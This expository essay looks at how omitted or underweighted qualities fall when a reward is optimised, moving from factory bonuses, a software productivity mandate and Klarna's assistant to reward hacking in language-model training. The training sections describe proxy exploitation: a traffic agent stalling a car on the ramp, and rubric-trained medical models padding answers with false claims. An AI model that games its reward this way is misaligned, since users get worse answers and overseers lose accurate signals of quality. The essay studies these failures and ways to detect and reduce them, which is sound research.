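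A language model earns no wage, so the nearest equivalent for the support assistant is to leave the ticket count out of its training reward and instruct it to divide its effort between closing tickets and checking repairs. How well this works depends on how much checking the model does without a reward. Wang and Huang treat that part of behaviour as unaffected by the evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker everything else. A company could likewise reward one system for closing tickets and use a separate one, which isn't rewarded for any count, to check the repairs.

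### Bonuses in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) looked for this trade-off among 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, in southeastern China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms or fitting parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not record who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret and count each worker's defects hour by hour, so they could measure an omitted quality that the workers had every reason to think nobody was tracking.

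Each worker began with a few hours on normal pay. Half the workers then had a round with a bonus, while the other half got only a letter encouraging them to work hard, and the groups swapped in the next round. The bonus paid workers for each item above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. In one session a typical worker earned an extra 40% of a day's pay.

Workers produced about 16% more per hour with the bonus than with the letter alone, and Hong and colleagues estimate that their defect rate was 72% higher. The direction of the change in quality is more certain than its size. The raw average defect rate rose from 1.2% with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus, an increase of a third that narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The 72% comes from a regression on logarithms that compares each worker's results across rounds. About a quarter of the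 hourly records showed no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that the size of this number does not affect the result.

The letter alone raised output by about 9% over normal. Defects did not rise significantly in the regression, though the plain average rose here too, from 0.9% to 1.2%. This suggests that the workers could work faster without doing worse work, and that they let quality slip because the bonus paid for speed.

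The trade-off appeared only in the factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage. There, the bonus raised output by 29% and defects by 97% compared with the letter. In the factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already near their limit. Paying by the piece may still have lowered quality there. According to the theory, those workers had moved effort from quality to quantity before the experiment began, so a further bonus could show only the last part of the fall in quality. The factories also chose their own pay systems, so the comparison between the two groups was not randomised. Similarly, if an assistant has already been trained for a long time on ticket counts, a test that adds a little more training may find almost no further loss.

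The bonus could still have been worthwhile even with more defects. Suppose a worker makes 100 items an hour without the bonus and 116 with it, and each item can have at most one defect. Defects rise from 1.2 an hour to 1.9 according to the plain averages, or to 2.4 according to the regression estimate. The factory therefore gets 16 more items an hour for about one more defect. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if a defect costs as much as 13 to 25 items, depending on which estimate is right. That is unlikely for the packaging of a wall clock, but quite possible for a part that can ruin an expensive device.

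The design depended on secrecy. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier studies found little or no trade-off, often in workplaces where managers could see quality even though they did not pay for it. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had earlier offered a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that workers sacrificed quality. A quality that the reward omits can therefore still have some protection if workers expect someone to notice it. Training a model on a ticket count provides no such protection, because updates depend on the score and not on what a manager might see later.

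### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where output doubled and the usual signs of poor quality hardly changed. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within twelve months with the help of AI tools, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

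Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total.

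This doesn't seem to be a counterexample to the multitask model. For that, a stronger reward for output would have to have caused the increase while effort stayed fixed, and neither seems to be true. Output rose by only about 10% at the date of the mandate. Most of the gain came as individual developers started to use AI tools and then used them more. The developers chose when to start, so the size of the tools' effect is uncertain. The tools also increased how much work a developer could do. In the budget example, an assistant with 200 units instead of 100 could close more tickets and check more repairs.

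Reviewers' time increased much less. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each roughly doubled. The count of merged pull requests does not measure this load or the drop in human review that accompanied it. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If these comparisons cover the same months, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold from early 2025.

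The decline in review also makes the quality measures harder to interpret. He and colleagues observe that a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. A revert requires someone to notice the fault and decide to undo the change. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but pull requests rose faster, so reverts fell as a share of the total. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests on the same basis. It is impossible to tell from the data whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two, which counts against new faults as the explanation.

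He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their study is good evidence for this. They rightly do not rule out other harm to quality. Their measures miss incidents, maintainability, and defects that lead to neither a revert nor a quick fix, so they are too narrow to show that the omitted qualities were preserved.

### When the saving is also the loss

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private contractor to do so. A contractor can save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards, but this makes the prison less safe. The loss of safety is a direct effect of the saving, whereas in the multitask model it would come from effort spent elsewhere. The contractor can make this saving without breaching the contract, because nobody can write down in advance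 everything that a good prison requires.

The manager of the prison puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the prison, C, are

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i) and C = C₀ − c(e).

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost by saving it, and β(i) is the gain from quality improvements after their own costs. The best choice for everyone together maximises c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i, so cost cutting should stop where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. At that point, one more unit of effort saves just enough money to cover both the effort and the quality lost.

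A private contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the lost quality. To be paid for a quality improvement, the contractor must negotiate with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, and stops cutting costs only where c′(e) = 1. Because the term b is missing from this objective, the contractor cuts costs too much. The contractor also puts too little effort into quality improvements, because it receives only half their value.

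The table shows a case with c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = e, ignoring quality improvements. One can read the units as thousands of dollars.

| Effort on cutting costs (e) | Money saved (c) | Quality lost (b) | Contractor's gain (c − e) | Total gain (c − b − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 6 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

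The total gain is highest at e = 1. The contractor continues to e = 4, where the bill is $8,000 lower and the total gain is zero. Hart and colleagues assume that no cut destroys more quality than it saves in money, but acknowledge that real cuts can, for instance when a contractor fails to train guards. If b is 1.5e instead of e, the contractor still stops at e = 4 and the total gain is −2, which is worse than making no cuts.

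A government employee needs permission for each saving, so the employee and the government bargain over the saving minus the lost quality. The employee maximises (k/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i, where k is the share of the gains that the government can't get without this particular employee. Even if k is 1, the employee gets only half the benefit and does too little. This is the row with e = 0.44 in the table, where the total gain is 1.78. The employee's weak incentives are much better here than the contractor's strong ones. But if cost cutting hardly harms quality, say b = e/10, the total gain is 3.6 with the contractor and only 2.8 with the employee.

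Hart and colleagues prove that private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower, because a contractor also has at least as strong a reason to make improvements as an in-house provider. The case for keeping a service in-house is strongest when the loss of quality nearly cancels the money saved and contractors have little advantage in improving quality. Competition changes the result if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, since any decline in quality then lowers the price the contractor receives.

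Giving the unmeasured work to someone else helps in the multitask model, but it doesn't prevent a loss caused by the cost saving itself. An AI company can save money with a smaller model, shorter replies or fewer transfers to human staff, and the customer may notice any of these as a drop in quality. In the prison model, it helps that someone who bears the loss must approve the saving.

### Klarna's support assistant

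The best-known case in AI services is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its new assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). According to a customer story published by OpenAI, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven, and Klarna expected profits to improve by $40 million in 2024. That is about $1.45 per conversation if the monthly number stayed the same all year. In the terms of the prison model, the assistant was worth having if the average loss of quality per conversation was worth less than that to customers.

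Klarna's claims also covered quality. It said that satisfaction scores were on par with those of human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, which is close to a measure of whether problems stayed solved. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the drive for automation had lowered quality, and that quality is at risk once cost becomes the dominant criterion, according to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, which relays a Bloomberg report of May 2025. Klarna began a trial, with only two agents at that point, in which human agents work remotely and log in when needed. Siemiatkowski said that customers should always know they can speak to a person if they want to.

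Both accounts could be accurate. The 2024 claims covered a single month, and quality may have fallen later. An average can also mislead if the assistant takes the simpler chats. Suppose human agents used to get satisfaction scores of 4.3 out of 5 on simple problems and 3.5 on hard ones. If the assistant now handles the simple problems and scores 3.5, it matches the human agents, who handle only the hard ones, but customers with simple problems are less satisfied than before. Siemiatkowski may also have been talking more about the hiring freeze and the company's general attention to cost than about the assistant's answers.

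Klarna kept using AI in 2025 while also keeping a role for people. Mezha.Media reports that it was rebuilding its technology to make more use of machine learning, planned a digital financial assistant, and still expected its workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna had about 3,000 employees in February 2026, down from around 7,000 in 2022, and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030. According to CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs*, he also said that more and more of the remaining jobs would be about relationships with merchants and consumers.

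None of these figures measures the quality of support. The concession is one executive's judgement, without a published comparison of customers before and after, and he made it while saying Klarna would invest in human service. It is reasonable evidence that a company can come to regret how much weight it gave to cost, but weak evidence about how much quality Klarna lost or whether the assistant was the cause.

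### Penalties on length

Developers can also subtract a penalty for computing time from a model's training reward. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time. The simplest penalty is a fixed amount p per token, which makes the reward s − pn, where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tokens.

Suppose the support assistant's typical reply takes 1,000 tokens. It uses 600 to work out an answer that is correct 90% of the time, and 150 to double-check it, which raises this to 93%. Another 150 explain the answer to the customer, and 100 are padding. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the double-check adds 0.03 to the expected score and only 0.015 to the penalty, so keeping it raises the reward. The explanation and the padding add nothing to the score, so the reply with the highest reward omits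 both. It uses 25% fewer tokens and is still correct 93% of the time. With a penalty of 0.0003 per token, the double-check adds 0.045 to the penalty, so the reply with the highest reward omits it too. That reply uses 40% fewer tokens than the original but is correct only 90% of the time.

A moderate penalty per token preserves the double-check because the reward includes correctness. Any penalty, however small, favors dropping the explanation, which adds tokens but earns no reward, just as courtesy only adds cost when the measure is tickets per dollar. Customers are glad to lose the padding, and if replies contained nothing else to cut, the penalty would resemble the prison model's harmless case, in which savings barely affect quality. But an evaluation that records only tokens and correct answers would show the same result at the lower penalty whether the missing 250 tokens were all padding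 or included the explanation.

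## Training experiments: which qualities fall when the score rises

A company that leaves a quality out of its reward often doesn't measure that quality anywhere else. Experimenters can avoid this by writing both the proxy and the true reward themselves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did so in four simulations: motorway traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained systems on nine faulty proxies, then scored those systems on the true reward.

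### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan and colleagues sort the proxies into three types. In "misweighting", the proxy includes the right qualities but gives them the wrong weights. In an "ontological" error, the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time, which is a form of bad measurement. In a "scope" error, the proxy measures the right thing but only in some places. If a city monitors speed on motorways but not on side streets, its proxy can be described either as measuring congestion badly or as omitting the side streets.

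The taxonomy has no separate type for omission, but two of the proxies it labels ontological are omissions. The COVID proxy includes health and economic costs but leaves out political cost. The insulin proxy includes the patient's health risk but not the price of the insulin, while the true reward is the expected cost of the whole treatment.

As the trained networks grew larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the only one with a scope error. Both proxies that omitted a quality were among the five. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish that omitting a quality does more harm than underweighting it, but they suggest that it does.

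In four of the five cases the fall was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the system controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merge the car, which slows the others slightly, while larger networks stop it on the ramp and leave it there. The many cars already on the motorway then don't have to brake, so average speed rises, but average commuting time also rises because the passengers on the ramp never arrive. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, and extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

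Longer training can have a similar effect to a larger network. In Riverraid, a proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell, as in the budget example. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have given little warning, because it was strong and positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell.

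### How rubric training works

Nobody can write down the true reward for a medical answer the way Pan and colleagues did for traffic, so developers who train language models on open-ended questions often use a rubric for each question. The model writes a group of answers, a verifier checks each one against the rubric to determine its reward, and training favours the answers whose reward is above the group's average. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

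The formula given earlier covered rubrics that list only desirable properties. Mahmoud and colleagues also give a general version, in which undesirable properties have negative weights:

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ|w|.

Here g is 1 if the verifier decides that a criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights, so an answer earns credit for each fault it avoids.

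The refund rubric had weights of 5, 3 and 2. Suppose it also gives a weight of −2 to making a false statement. A reply that has everything the rubric asks for but makes a false statement scores 10/12, or 0.83. An honest reply without the link, which is worth 3, scores 9/12, or 0.75. Training on this rubric therefore favours the reply with the false statement. If the penalty is 4, the scores are 0.71 and 0.79, and training favours the honest reply.

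Training can also change answers in ways that no criterion mentions. If longer answers meet more criteria, for example, training will make answers longer.

### A medical model that wins with the rubric and loses without it

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They trained on each subject twice, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the results but took no part in training.

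They first measured verifier failure. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, like the refund reply that gives the deadline but not the form.

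To look for faults in the rubric itself, the researchers compared the original model with the medical model trained with the strong verifier. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On 304 of the 432 questions without ties, the panel favoured the trained model when using the rubric and the original when judging without it.

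The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities and the answer overall, each from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training. The last column is for questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model did not train on these questions.

| Quality | Change on medical questions | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
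| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Conciseness fell the most, from 5.71 to 2.80, as the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Theorem 1 predicts that a competing, unmentioned quality falls to the bottom of the scale only in the limit, and this training stopped after five passes through the data.

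The judges without the rubric still had criteria. They rated the five named qualities before giving an overall score, and were instructed to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. This nearly describes the trained model's answers, so more neutral instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the original.

The scale for factual correctness also counts errors rather than measuring the share of claims that are wrong. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four incorrect claims gets a 3. An answer nearly three times as long can therefore get a lower rating even if each of its claims is as reliable as before. Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence for this. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward content contained more incorrect claims than other answers to the same question, but not a higher proportion of them.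 Patients who read the longer answer still see more false statements, so the loss is real, but training may not have made the individual claims less reliable.

### What the rubrics ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics cause this result because they mostly reward answers for containing things. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria, which are met when an answer contains something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, account for 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which are met when the judge finds an answer free of errors or other faults, account for 8.6%. During training, the rate at which answers met presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

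A rubric that lists ten facts an answer should mention can't also list every false or irrelevant statement the answer might make. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 4% of the total weight, and a 30% chance of being false. If no criterion penalizes the falsehood, adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.4 percentage points. Leaving it out would score better only if the rubric deducted more than about 1.3 points for the false statement.

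By this account, correctness is underweighted on average, because criteria that require the judge to verify whether claims are true have 3.6% of the weight. It is omitted only for questions whose rubrics have no such criterion.

The losses were smaller on HealthBench, where presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with their explanation, but it is weak support, because the model had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics in both cases and the judges in the table saw no rubric. A more balanced rubric can explain why the panel favoured the trained model less often when it used the HealthBench rubrics (68% of questions without ties, compared with 86%), but not why the answers lost less quality. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of the rubrics used in training, which Mahmoud and colleagues name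 as a next step.

The paper lists other limits too. The judges are models and may share blind spots with the verifiers. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that comparison covered individual criteria, not overall ratings. Each configuration was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results. The link between presence criteria and longer answers is a correlation and may not be causal.

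### Other runs and other subjects

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar pattern at two model sizes and with every random seed, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Coverage of the rubric's content rose by five points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The same judge scored both, so the difference came from the criteria. One judge working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in about two pairs out of three, and a judge from another model family, also without a rubric, preferred it in nearly all pairs.

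The pattern did not hold for every subject. The two judges disagreed in science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and in creative or other writing tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a smaller loss in science than in medicine. With the strong verifier, overall quality fell by 0.31 in science and 0.95 in medicine. With the weak verifier, it fell by 1.65 and 2.26, so the strong verifier removed more than half of the loss in both subjects.

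A better judge can't make up for a bad list of criteria, though. *RubricBench* (2026) tested this with 100 pairs of answers and two human raters. The raters picked the better answer 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but 61.0% with rubrics generated by a model. With the same change, a Gemini model's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, which is close to guessing. The human raters could presumably see what was wrong with many of the answers but had no criterion under which to count it, although the generated rubrics may have had other faults besides omissions.

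This kind of loss is easy to miss when a model of reward hacking includes only the judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias and random noise. A judge without bias or noise would then give exactly the true reward, so the equation doesn't account for omissions in the rubric.

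### A falling quality inside a rising total

Sometimes the rubric includes the quality that falls, but the total score hides the loss. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on RubricHub rubrics for chat, science and medicine. On chat, the rubric reward kept rising, while the model's results on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark that compares whole answers, rose and then fell.

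To find out why, they sorted the chat criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The rubric reward is the weighted average of the scores on these dimensions, so the total can rise even when a dimension with little weight falls. For example, if content has 90% of the weight and style 10%, a gain of 0.10 in content and a loss of 0.30 in style raise the total by 0.06. In the experiment, communication style stayed roughly flat while the total rose.

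The flat line could hide a loss, because the dimensions overlap. A well-organised answer may meet criteria for both reasoning and style, so better reasoning raises the style score too. Xia and colleagues remove this overlap with a method called Cholesky whitening. It puts the dimensions in order and keeps only the part of each one that the earlier ones can't predict. With two standardised scores v₁ and v₂ and a correlation ρ between them, the remaining part of the second is

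u₂ = (v₂ − ρv₁) / √(1 − ρ²).

Suppose reasoning and style have a correlation of 0.6. An answer that is one standard deviation above average in reasoning should be 0.6 standard deviations above average in style. If it is 0.4 above, u₂ is −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. The value is negative because the style score, though above average, is lower than expected from the reasoning score.

After this correction, communication style and factual reliability both declined clearly. A quality's remainder can fall even when the quality itself improves, if it improves less than the others. Xia and colleagues found more direct evidence of decline in the conciseness criteria, which have a third of the weight within communication style. Scores on these criteria fell steadily. The model was meeting more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant content.

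Since the rubric includes conciseness, this is underweighting and not omission, so splitting the total into parts could reveal it.

### Making every dimension count

Xia and colleagues' method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, standardises the scores on each dimension within the group of answers and then averages the dimensions with equal weights. The table uses invented scores for four answers, with 90% of the rubric's weight on content and 10% on style.

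| Answer | Content | Style | Rubric total | Average of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | +0.89 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | −0.89 |

Training on the rubric total favours answer A most, despite its poor style. Equal competition instead favours B, which is nearly as good as A on content and much better on style.

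Averaging the unstandardised scores equally is simpler but gave worse results. On Arena-Hard, its average score late in training was 64.8, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary rubric total and 72.5 for equal competition. Xia and colleagues explain that without standardisation, whichever dimension varies most between answers dominates the average. Under equal competition, the total rubric reward rose about as fast as with the ordinary total, so the method did not just slow training down. Its answers were also 13% shorter by the end.

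*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. A model rewarded on the same criteria at every step can learn a superficial way to satisfy them, such as opening every answer with a tidy list. The method therefore ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step, usually 30% to 50% of them. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

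The experiment tested the effect of dropping rubric criteria during training, using a stronger judge and rubrics that the model had not trained on. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropping half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% gave a slightly lower score in medicine than no dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to cover the important parts of an answer.

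Randomly dropping criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the shared requirement half the time. This added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model.

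Xia and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary rubric training. The table shows average scores over steps 400 to 600, with the untrained model for reference.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Rubric total | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Equal competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
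| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Equal competition scores highest on chat and science. In medicine it scores about the same as dropout, and Xia and colleagues note that the medical rubrics spread their weight most evenly, which leaves less to correct. Even the model trained on the ordinary rubric total beats the untrained model on every benchmark. This is consistent with the medical result of Mahmoud and colleagues, because HealthBench and ResearchQA also score answers with rubrics and may reward the same completeness. Arena-Hard compares whole answers instead, and its result agrees with the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that judges without a rubric prefer the trained model in dialogue.

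Neither equal competition nor dropout can reward a quality that the whole rubric omits. Equal competition divides the reward among the dimensions that the rubric covers. Dropping a random share f of the criteria scales the average pressure on each one by the same factor, 1 − f, and mainly adds noise for answers that depend on a single criterion. A quality with no criterion gets no reward in any random selection. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also scores answers with a rubric, so their gains show less overfitting to the training rubric and its judge, but they don't show that omitted qualities recovered.

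### Recovering dimensions that the rubric lacks

The rubric for a single question covers only two to five of the dimensions. To fill the gaps, Xia and colleagues add a score from a preference model, which rates an answer as a whole and has learned to predict which answers people prefer. They put this score last in the whitening order, so that the method removes the part of it that the rubric's dimensions can predict. The remainder becomes an extra dimension with the same weight as the others. They call this step Residual Semantic Dimension Completion.

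| Reward used in training | Average late score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Rubric total | 67.4 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric total plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Equal competition with the preference score as another dimension | 78.1 |
| The same, with overlap removed | 79.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the preference score, which alone beats the rubric total by 9.7 points. Combining it with the rubric and removing the overlap adds another 2.5 points. This suggests that the preference score reflects a lot that the rubrics miss, though part of the advantage may come from the benchmark, which also scores whole answers and so resembles a preference score more than a rubric.

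The method doesn't identify what the recovered dimension measures. The remainder may include warmth or readability, but it also includes any mistakes and biases of the preference model that the rubric can't predict. Whitening can magnify them. If the rubric's dimensions have a correlation of 0.95 with the preference score, only about 10% of the score's variance remains, and whitening multiplies the remainder by about 3.2 to give it the same spread as the other dimensions. When the rubric is nearly complete, much of what whitening magnifies could be noise.

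Xia and colleagues tested this method only on chat, because they had no ready-made preference models for science or medicine. Judges without a rubric found the clearest losses in medicine, so the method has not been tested in the field where it would be most useful.

### Judgements from outside the rubric

Checks that use only the rubric can catch a lenient verifier or a falling dimension, but they can't find a dimension the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one such check that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has learned to follow the rubric. This measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and showed when to stop training with a weak verifier. In the medical run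 with the strong verifier, however, it kept improving until the end, even though the panel judging without the rubric still preferred the original model.

Detecting omitted qualities therefore requires some judgement made independently of the rubric, which can be useful even before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use one model to write bad answers that still meet every criterion, and a separate judge to confirm the fault. In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Another model then adds the missing criterion. Rubrics improved this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The search can find only faults that the first model produces and the judge detects.

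Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad systems without judging quality directly. They compared each system's actions with those of a trusted system that people had checked, and treated a large difference as a warning. Each of their three detectors did poorly on at least one task, where it had a less than 60% chance of ranking a random bad system as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. A system can also act differently because it is better, so difference alone can't distinguish improvement from harm.

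The outside judgement also has to stay out of the reward. Yang, Guo and their co-workers used their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it costs twenty times as much as the training judge. As a result, the model never trained on the stronger judge's scores. When a company adds a preference score to the reward, training starts to favour whatever the preference model overrates, and the company needs a different judgement to detect this.

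## Unstated requirements and how they come to light

An outside judge can detect an omitted quality only if the judge already cares about it. Often somebody does care but has never said so, and the reasons vary. A traveller who asks an assistant to plan a week in China assumes the plan will mention visas. A customer may find one reply clearer than another without being able to explain why. An engineer who has tested a robot only on grass and dirt has never had to think about lava. Some requirements are too numerous to list, such as all the false statements an answer should avoid.

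The reason for the omission affects which remedy can work. Asking about visas is enough to remind the traveller. Asking the customer what makes a reply clear may get no useful answer, but showing them two replies might get one. The engineer needs a robot that is careful on unfamiliar ground.

### Qualities that people notice only when they are missing

Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984), in *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, argued that improving a product does not always make customers more satisfied. They sorted product features by how customers react to them, and tried this out in a consumer survey about television sets and table clocks. *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (1993), a guide for companies, illustrates the categories with a car. Fuel economy is "one-dimensional", because satisfaction rises and falls with it. A radio aerial that retracts by itself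 is "attractive", because it pleases people who have it but people without it don't miss it. Brakes are "must-be", because poor brakes make the driver dissatisfied but good ones never raise satisfaction above neutral. Customers can also be indifferent to a feature, such as a cigarette lighter.

Surveys that ask people what they want tend to miss must-be qualities. Customers regard these qualities as basic and are unlikely to mention them, according to *What Is the Kano Model?* by the software company microTOOL. If the company with the support assistant asks its customers what they would like, they may ask for faster replies, but hardly anyone will ask for the assistant to state the refund deadline correctly. A reward based on their answers would omit accuracy. Satisfaction scores also barely reflect a must-be quality until it starts to fail. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a quality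 has low sensitivity while it is fully present, so a company that rewards only the most sensitive qualities would leave it out.

Kano's questionnaire gets around this by asking people how they would feel if the product had a given feature and how they would feel if it did not. The possible answers are "I like it that way", "It must be that way", "I am neutral", "I can live with it that way" and "I dislike it that way". Someone who is neutral about good brakes but dislikes poor ones has described a must-be quality, while someone who likes good fuel economy and dislikes poor fuel economy has described a one-dimensional one. The question about absence is also close to the judgement required by Neth's Actual Balance condition, whether losing one quality entirely would leave people worse off than they are now.

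The questionnaire can classify only the requirements it includes. The guide recommends visiting customers to draw up the list. Complaints are another source, though Mikulić and Prebežac (2011), in *A critical review of techniques for classifying quality attributes*, consider them a valid way to classify qualities, but of questionable reliability.

### How often models guess what nobody told them

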